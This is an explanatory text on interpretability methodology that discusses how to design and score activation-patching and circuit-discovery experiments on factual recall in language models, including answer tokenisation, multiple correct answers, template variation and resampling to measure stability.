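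Researchers disagree about whether to count boosts that apply to all candidate answers equally. Zhang and Nanda see it as an advantage that the logit difference ignores a head that raises the logits of all names equally. *Summing Up the Facts* argues that identifying the type of answer needed is an important part of predicting the next token, and that researchers should say so when they leave it out. Both positions are reasonable, and an experimenter can easily record a second score, such as the average logit of all candidate cities relative to the average for the whole vocabulary.

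A single raw logit can't distinguish a change in the answers from a shift in the entire vocabulary, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the output probabilities unchanged. This is one reason *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) reports probabilities alongside logits.

### Attributes that the prompt doesn't ask for

Subject heads cause a different problem because they extract their usual attributes whatever attribute the prompt is about. For "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of these heads still raises the score of "basketball". *Summing Up the Facts* calls this misfiring. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the model ranks "France" first but "Paris" third, ahead of "China" at fourteenth. "Rome" also ranks third in the same prompt about the Colosseum.

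A patch can therefore raise the logit of "Paris" without the model using the words "in the city of". To estimate how much of the effect doesn't depend on those words, the experimenter can patch the same component between "The Eiffel Tower was designed by" and "The Colosseum was designed by", and still score "Paris" against "Rome". Suppose the patch raises the logit difference by 4 with the city template and by 3 with the architect template. About three quarters of the effect would occur whether or not the prompt asks for a city. This is a rough estimate, because the relation can influence where subject heads attend.

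Choosing answers less closely tied to the subject would reduce the problem, but models tend to know few such facts. For example, Michael Jordan is strongly associated with basketball and much less with anything else. Some attention heads also extract several related attributes together. One head in Pythia-2.8b extracts a country's name, currency and cities.

*RAVEL* (2024), a dataset for testing whether interpretability methods can separate attributes, lists each city's country, continent, language and time zone. Experimenters could use it to find pairs of cities that differ in the attribute of interest but share others. For example, Lyon and Montreal have the same main language but are in different countries.

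### Answers with several tokens

The number of tokens in an answer is associated with how late in the model's layers the answer appears. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used TunedLens, a trained probe that converts the state after any layer into a prediction of the next token. For facts from the MQuAKE dataset that the models recalled correctly, they recorded the first layer at which the correct token ranked top.

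| Token | Pythia-6.9B | Llama3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single-token answer | Layer 15 | Layer 20 |
| First token of a multi-token answer | Layer 25 | Layer 25 |

Later tokens of an answer appear at earlier layers. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first, second and third tokens appeared at about layers 27, 20 and 12 on average. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token appears at the latest layer because the model has to anticipate the rest of the answer. Adding "New" to both prompts therefore has a drawback, since recall might then appear to happen earlier than it does for answers scored on their first token.

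But token count may not be the cause. The single-token and multi-token answers come from different facts, and a word usually has its own token because it is common. Early layers favour common tokens. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, over 75% of top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens. The gap between single-token and multi-token answers also disappeared when the models gave a wrong answer of the right kind. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a wrong first token is easier to produce, but the multi-token facts that the models recalled correctly may also have been harder.

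Whatever the cause, mixing single-token and longer answers in one set of pairs can give misleading results about where the model recalls facts. Suppose that patching the residual stream at the final position has an effect of 0 before the answer appears and 1 afterwards. In Pythia-6.9B, the curve would then jump at layer 15 for single-token answers and at layer 25 for longer ones. With half of each, the average effect would be 0.5 between those layers, as if the model recalled every fact in two stages. Averaging the layers themselves would also mislead, because the study had 1,397 single-token prompts for this model and 762 with longer answers, so the weighted average is layer 18.5, where neither group's answers typically appear.

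Pairing a single-token answer with a multi-token one could also make the patching maps differ by direction. For example, at layer 20 the final-position state in the "Paris" run may already contain the answer, while the state in the "New Delhi" run does not yet contain even the answer's first token. Patching from the "Paris" run into the "New Delhi" run could then transfer a finished answer, while patching the other way would transfer only an intermediate step.

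The safest design matches the answers within each pair on token count and reports single-token and multi-token pairs separately. Lu and colleagues keep only facts whose true and false answers are both one token, which is cleaner still but would remove 35% of the Pythia-6.9B prompts above and favour common answers. None of this shows how answer length affects patching at the last subject token, because the study tracked predictions only where the model produces the answer.

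### Questions with several correct answers

The prompt "A large city in France is" has many correct answers, and a model may give several high probability at once. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They kept the cases where all three answers were correct, which for Llama were 122 of 168 countries but only 261 of 2,077 artists.

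They found that the MLP blocks raised the logits of all three answers at every step, including those the model had already given. From about layer 28, attention began to push the earlier answers down again. A successful patch from a French prompt into an Italian one is therefore likely to raise several French cities, and the measured effect depends on which of them the experimenter scores. Suppose the four logits are as follows:

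| | "Paris" | "Lyon" | "Rome" | "Milan" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swapped run | 10 | 9 | 14 | 12 |
| Patched run | 14 | 9 | 12 | 10 |

"Paris" minus "Rome" rises by 6, while "Lyon" minus "Milan" rises by only 2. The obvious remedy is to score each set of answers together:

set score = log(total probability of French answers) − log(total probability of Italian answers)

This rises by 5.7, from −3.8 to 1.9. It is close to the result for "Paris" and "Rome" because the most likely answers dominate each total, so we can learn little from it about the less likely ones.

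Zhang and Nanda score sets of answers in a task where the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. They add up the probabilities of all the valid years or, in a logit-based version, add up the logits of the later years and subtract those of the earlier ones. The logit sum is less suitable for a subject swap if the two answer sets differ in size. With three French answers and two Italian ones, adding 1 to every logit would raise the score by 1 without changing the model's output probabilities. Using the average logit of each set avoids this.

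The two sets can also overlap. French and German are official languages of both Switzerland and Belgium, so neither can distinguish the two countries. Without the shared answers, the score would compare Italian and Romansh with Dutch. If the model would normally answer "German" for Switzerland, that score would omit most of the evidence about what the model recalls.

Synonyms cause a similar problem in relations that seem to have only one answer. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021) points out that "Whirlpool bath" can have a low probability because "Bathtub" takes much of it. Losing probability to a synonym doesn't by itself change a logit difference, but a patch that raises "soccer" instead of "football" will score too low. *Summing Up the Facts* avoids such answers, which is partly why its dataset is so small. Some datasets list only one answer per fact, as *Linearity of Relation Decoding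 in Transformer Language Models* does even for the colours of fruits, so the experimenter has to find the others.

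## Tests that vary frequency, wording or the contrast itself

Even carefully matched pairs are only one sample, usually with one template and one partner for each landmark, and a different sample might yield a different set of important components. Several research groups have kept a task fixed, changed one property of the inputs, and checked whether the important components change. If they do, the model may be doing the task differently, or the method may have picked out a different part of the same process.

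Most of this evidence comes from tasks other than factual recall. Only *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) locates components with factual prompts, and it uses just a few. Most of the other papers compare circuits, which are sets of components and the connections between them (edges) that reproduce most of the model's performance on a task. They usually measure overlap as the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, so identical circuits score 1 and circuits with no shared edges score 0.

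### Rare and common tokens

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) varied how common the prompt words were in a copying task. The model reads five unrelated words, a target word and ten more unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to predict the target. For the corrupted prompt, they replaced the second copy of the five words with random ones. Copying requires no factual knowledge, so they could change the words without changing the task.

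The experiment grouped words into four bands by their frequency in the Pile, the training corpus of the Pythia models. Every word was a single lowercase token, and the bands had the same mix of word lengths. A control condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. The circuits were extracted with ACDC, an algorithm that removes an edge if cutting it barely changes the output. Three runs for each of the five conditions, in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, gave 75 circuits.

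Most of the circuits' apparent specialisation by word frequency was no larger than the variation between repeated runs. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were bigger. In Pythia-1.4b, for example, the circuits contained 3.2% of the model's edges for the rarest band and 2.5% for the most common. Only 27% of the edges in this model's circuits appeared in all five conditions, but even two circuits from the same band had an average overlap of just 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands.

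Bayat Makou and colleagues then took the edges that all five conditions shared, added those found in only one band, and measured accuracy on every band. In Pythia-1.4b, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 points on the others. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. They call this mismatch between structure and function "phantom specialization".

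Activation patching supported this conclusion. In the four larger models, copying the residual stream at the final position from one prompt into another led to a prediction of the source prompt's target at least 94% of the time. Whether the two prompts came from the same band made almost no difference.

Frequency had one clear effect, on timing. Bayat Makou and colleagues decoded the residual stream into a prediction after each layer and found that the prediction settled later for rare words. In Pythia-1.4b, the delay was about 29% of the model's depth, or 7 of its 24 layers. If factual recall behaves similarly, a patching curve at the final position could shift by several layers between common and rare answers even if the model recalls both in the same way.

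The main tests were repeated on subject–verb agreement, where the model chooses between "is" and "are". Circuits again worked well across frequency bands, but those for rare words were not consistently larger than those for common words.

### Would these tests detect a real difference?

The tests might have found no functional difference because they can't detect one. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to answer in two ways, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. With one cue, the model had to copy a token from the prompt, and with the other it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a fixed table memorised in training. The second rule is the closest to factual recall in their experiments.

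Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and removing MLP blocks did the opposite. ACDC then found circuits that overlapped by 0.79 within a rule and 0.21 between rules. Adding the edges specific to one rule did not improve performance on the other. The method can therefore detect a real difference, at least when it is as clear-cut as this one. It is unknown whether it would detect subtler differences in a large pretrained model.

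The more important limit for subject swaps is that these circuits don't record token positions, because ACDC keeps or removes each edge at all positions together. Suppose a model used the same MLP block at the last subject token for famous landmarks, but one token later for obscure ones. The two circuits would contain the same edges, although their patching maps would peak at different positions. In a small follow-up check, the spread of importance across positions differed slightly more between frequency bands than between repeated runs. The differences were tiny but statistically reliable. So the copying experiment is good evidence that rare and common words can share a mechanism, but weak evidence that they would give the same map of layers and positions.

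### Different wordings of the same task

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found much larger differences when they varied the template. They gave GPT-2 small 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in different templates and extracted a circuit for each prompt. The circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. The template also affected the circuits in Pythia-160M and in two other tasks. Wu et al. argue that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find because people can phrase the task in countless ways.

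Low overlap alone doesn't prove this, because the copying circuits in Pythia-1.4b also shared fewer than half their edges and still worked on one another's inputs. But Wu and colleagues report one failed transfer. They extracted a circuit from one prompt to encourage plural verbs, but patching it in another prompt encouraged singular ones. This failure is more informative than low overlap, though it is only a single case.

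*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that some of these differences are real. It studies indirect object identification, the name-completion task from earlier sections, using a method to find the signals that make each attention head attend where it does. Circuits for individual prompts formed clear clusters. The same heads received systematically different signals in different clusters, which corresponded to different ways of identifying the right name. The model also reused components across languages, but the signals were often specific to one language. Two maps can therefore highlight the same heads even when those heads do different things.

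As Bayat Makou and colleagues point out, the prompts in that experiment differed in both wording and structure, such as the order of the names. A model might reasonably handle them differently. Simple rewording may matter less. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares circuits before and after rewording prompts that ask a model to rate text. The specific edges changed, but the overlap in components stayed above 45% for every model, task and circuit size.

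Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, also found that circuits were fairly stable under paraphrasing, with an average overlap of 0.80, compared with only 0.56 when they resampled the original examples with replacement. Two differences between the experiments may explain why these figures seem to contradict Wu and colleagues' results. Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the prompts for subject–verb agreement, the task where Wu and colleagues found two nearly separate groups. They also extracted each circuit from a whole dataset, while Wu and colleagues extracted one per prompt. Averaging over a dataset can hide differences between individual prompts.

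Wording can change whether a model answers from memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested prompts in which the context conflicts with what the model learned in training. In Pythia models, changing a few framing words could shift the probability of answering from the context by 80 percentage points or more. By contrast, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that rephrasing factual questions made little difference to performance. The second result is probably more relevant to subject swaps, whose prompts don't normally contain a conflicting answer. But neither experiment identified the components involved, and a model can answer two wordings equally well using different components.

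### The Eiffel Tower in three sentences

Benz and colleagues traced facts in GPT-2 XL with random noise, using the method of Meng and colleagues, and recorded the layer it pointed to for different wordings:

| Prompt | Answer | Layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | Paris | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | Paris | 16 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | Paris | 20 |
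| The Space Needle is located in downtown | Seattle | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | Seattle | 14 |
| In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of | Seattle | 14 |

Benz and colleagues chose these examples by hand and report no statistics, so the table can't show how often wording has this effect. The results also tended to fall in a similar region of the model. If each peak stands for a window of ten layers, as in the 2022 maps, the windows around layers 12 and 16 share six layers, but those around 12 and 20 share only two. They conclude that this kind of tracing may not be suitable for assigning a fact to a single layer.

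The prompts with peaks at layers 16 and 20 both begin with "The Eiffel Tower", so their clean activations at "Tower" are identical. If both peaks occurred at that token, they can't show that the model builds its representation of the landmark at different depths. In that case, either the model must use the same activations differently when it processes the later words, or the random noise must have affected the two runs differently.

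A subject swap removes the second possibility. If two templates have the same words up to the end of the name, the difference d between the clean and swapped activations at the last subject token is the same in both. Only g, the output's sensitivity to that difference, can change. The prompt for layer 12 begins with "You can find the", so its activations at "Tower" are already different. An experimenter can therefore learn more by using two sets of templates, one that varies only the words after the subject and one that also varies the words before it.

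When the Space Needle prompt ended in "downtown", "Seattle" was already among the top ten tokens at layer 2 or 3, long before the layer that tracing identified. Benz and colleagues suspect that the model directly associates the two words. When they moved "downtown" to the start of the sentence, "Seattle" no longer appeared so early. In a subject swap, both prompts would contain "downtown", so this association would mostly cancel out.

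### Changing the contrast

The second prompt helps define what the experiment measures, so experimenters need to know how much the contrast can change before the map changes.

Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the token embeddings of GPT-2 small at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5, and searched for a new circuit each time. The circuits changed with the strength of the noise, and the overlap between them varied most, relative to its average, at around 0.2. In the mixture-of-experts experiment, Lu and colleagues kept the same expert throughout, and it restored about 8% of the gap at every noise level. The two results are compatible because a component can make a steady contribution and still drop out of the circuit when other components score slightly higher.

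The corresponding test for subject swaps would keep the Eiffel Tower as the clean subject and vary its partner. A landmark in Lyon changes the city but not the country, the Colosseum changes both, and a mountain in Peru also changes the type of landmark. If the same layers matter for all three, the result doesn't depend much on the partner. If different layers matter, the differences may show which properties each layer carries.

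Researchers who study protein models also have to choose what to replace. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied how these models fill in a missing amino acid when the sequence contains a repeated segment. To make the counterfactual, they replaced each amino acid in the other copy of the segment with its closest evolutionary substitute, which resembles swapping a landmark for a very similar one.

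They then compared circuits for exact repeats with circuits for repeats that contain mutations. The circuits overlapped considerably, but a circuit from mutated repeats performed fully on exact ones, while a circuit from exact repeats did not fully recover performance on mutated ones. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot reveal this asymmetry.

The circuit from mutated repeats was also larger, at about 17% of the model's components compared with 14%, and larger circuits have an advantage in such tests. In the copying experiment with Pythia-1.4b, the larger circuits for rarer words reached 92% accuracy on more common words, while the smaller circuits for common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. This asymmetry mostly reversed in subject–verb agreement, where the rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger. Comparing circuits of equal size would remove the advantage.

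### How much of the variation is real?

Some of the variation comes from the extraction method. On a year-completion task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues changed the settings of one method and obtained circuits of 10 and 28 edges from the same data. The circuits had almost the same error rate (0.20 and 0.19), but the reported overlap of 0.086 means they shared only three edges. If a model has several routes that each work, a slight change in the scores can change which one is selected by an algorithm that looks for a small circuit.

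Apart from the choice of edges, results also vary because an edge's effect differs from input to input. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small on individual inputs, and the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. So even a perfect measurement on one landmark can differ a lot from the average over landmarks.

An ordinary patching map should be less fragile than a circuit because it shows an effect at every layer and position instead of selecting a small set of components. But a claim that recall "peaks at layer 15" again singles out one layer. If layers 15 and 17 have average effects of 0.31 and 0.30, replacing a few prompt pairs could easily move the peak.

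Much of the difference between circuits for rare and common tokens is probably an artefact, although nobody has tested this for factual recall. Differences between templates are harder to dismiss as artefacts, because Franco and colleagues found that the same heads received different signals. Differences between contrasts are often real, but they may reflect a change in the question rather than an unstable answer.

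### A transfer test for subject swaps

An experimenter can distinguish these possibilities by building a map on one set of pairs and testing it on another. For example, an experimenter might want to know whether famous and obscure landmarks depend on the same MLP layers at the last subject token. Each pair contains two landmarks of similar popularity, and the famous and obscure sets are matched on everything else.

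1. Split each set into a selection half and a test half. All prompts about the same subject must go in the same half, including paraphrases.
2. In each selection half, find the five MLP layers with the largest average normalised effect at the last subject token. Leave out the first few layers, as Zhang and Nanda did.
3. Patch the five layers from the famous set together, on both test halves. Do the same with the five layers from the obscure set.
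4. Patch five randomly chosen layers as a baseline.

Here are two invented outcomes, given as normalised patching effects:

| Layers chosen on | Outcome 1: famous pairs | Outcome 1: obscure pairs | Outcome 2: famous pairs | Outcome 2: obscure pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Famous pairs | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Obscure pairs | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Random | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

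The useful comparison is within a column, because patches may have smaller effects on obscure landmarks whichever layers are chosen. In the first outcome, patching the layers chosen from the famous pairs has 94% (0.34/0.36) of the effect of patching the obscure pairs' own layers. The two groups can use the same layers even if the two lists of five differ. In the second outcome, the figure is only 28%, which is good evidence that the groups depend on different layers.

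A test should restore exactly the layers that the map selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that a core of shared edges in Pythia-1.4b appeared 85 percentage points more accurate when they preserved every outgoing connection from the selected components instead of only the selected edges. Selecting single layers but restoring ten-layer windows around them could similarly make two maps seem interchangeable when they are not.

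The same design can test the effect of wording, by using the same subjects in two templates, and the effect of the contrast, by pairing the same clean subjects with two sets of partners. Experimenters should also compare two random halves of the famous set to measure how much maps differ by chance.

### Reporting the spread

Repeating the analysis over resampled pairs shows how much the patching map depends on the particular landmarks. This takes almost no extra compute, because the experimenter can save the effect for each pair and recalculate the average without running the model again. Resampling takes much more compute for circuits. The 75 circuits in the copying experiment took about 736 hours of GPU time, which is why there were only three runs per condition.

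For a set the size of PairedFacts, one resample consists of 145 pairs drawn with replacement, with both directions of a pair kept together. Because some pairs are drawn more than once, a typical resample has about 92 distinct pairs. After 1,000 resamples, the experimenter can report a range for the effect at each layer and the number of times each layer had the largest effect. Suppose layer 15 has the largest effect in 540 resamples, layer 17 in 380, and other layers in 80. "Layers 15 to 17" would then be a fairer description of the peak than "layer 15".

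Pairs can inflate the spread of normalised errors when the full model's output barely differs between the clean and swapped inputs. Wu and colleagues found a prompt whose normalised error (0 is perfect) rose to around 80 as they added edges to its circuit. Errors this extreme usually occurred when the two outputs were nearly the same, which is another reason to exclude such pairs.

Méloux and colleagues suggest an average overlap above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. Patching maps have no equivalent threshold, and a single number would be less informative than the ranges.

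Small datasets also limit what a successful transfer can show. If the effect of a patch has a standard deviation of 0.3 across pairs, dividing 145 pairs into two groups gives a standard error of about 0.05 for the difference in their averages, so a difference of less than about 0.1 could easily be due to chance. Holding back half of each group for selecting layers would raise that threshold to about 0.14. A study of this size could detect the second outcome in the table, but it couldn't rule out a modest difference between famous and obscure landmarks.
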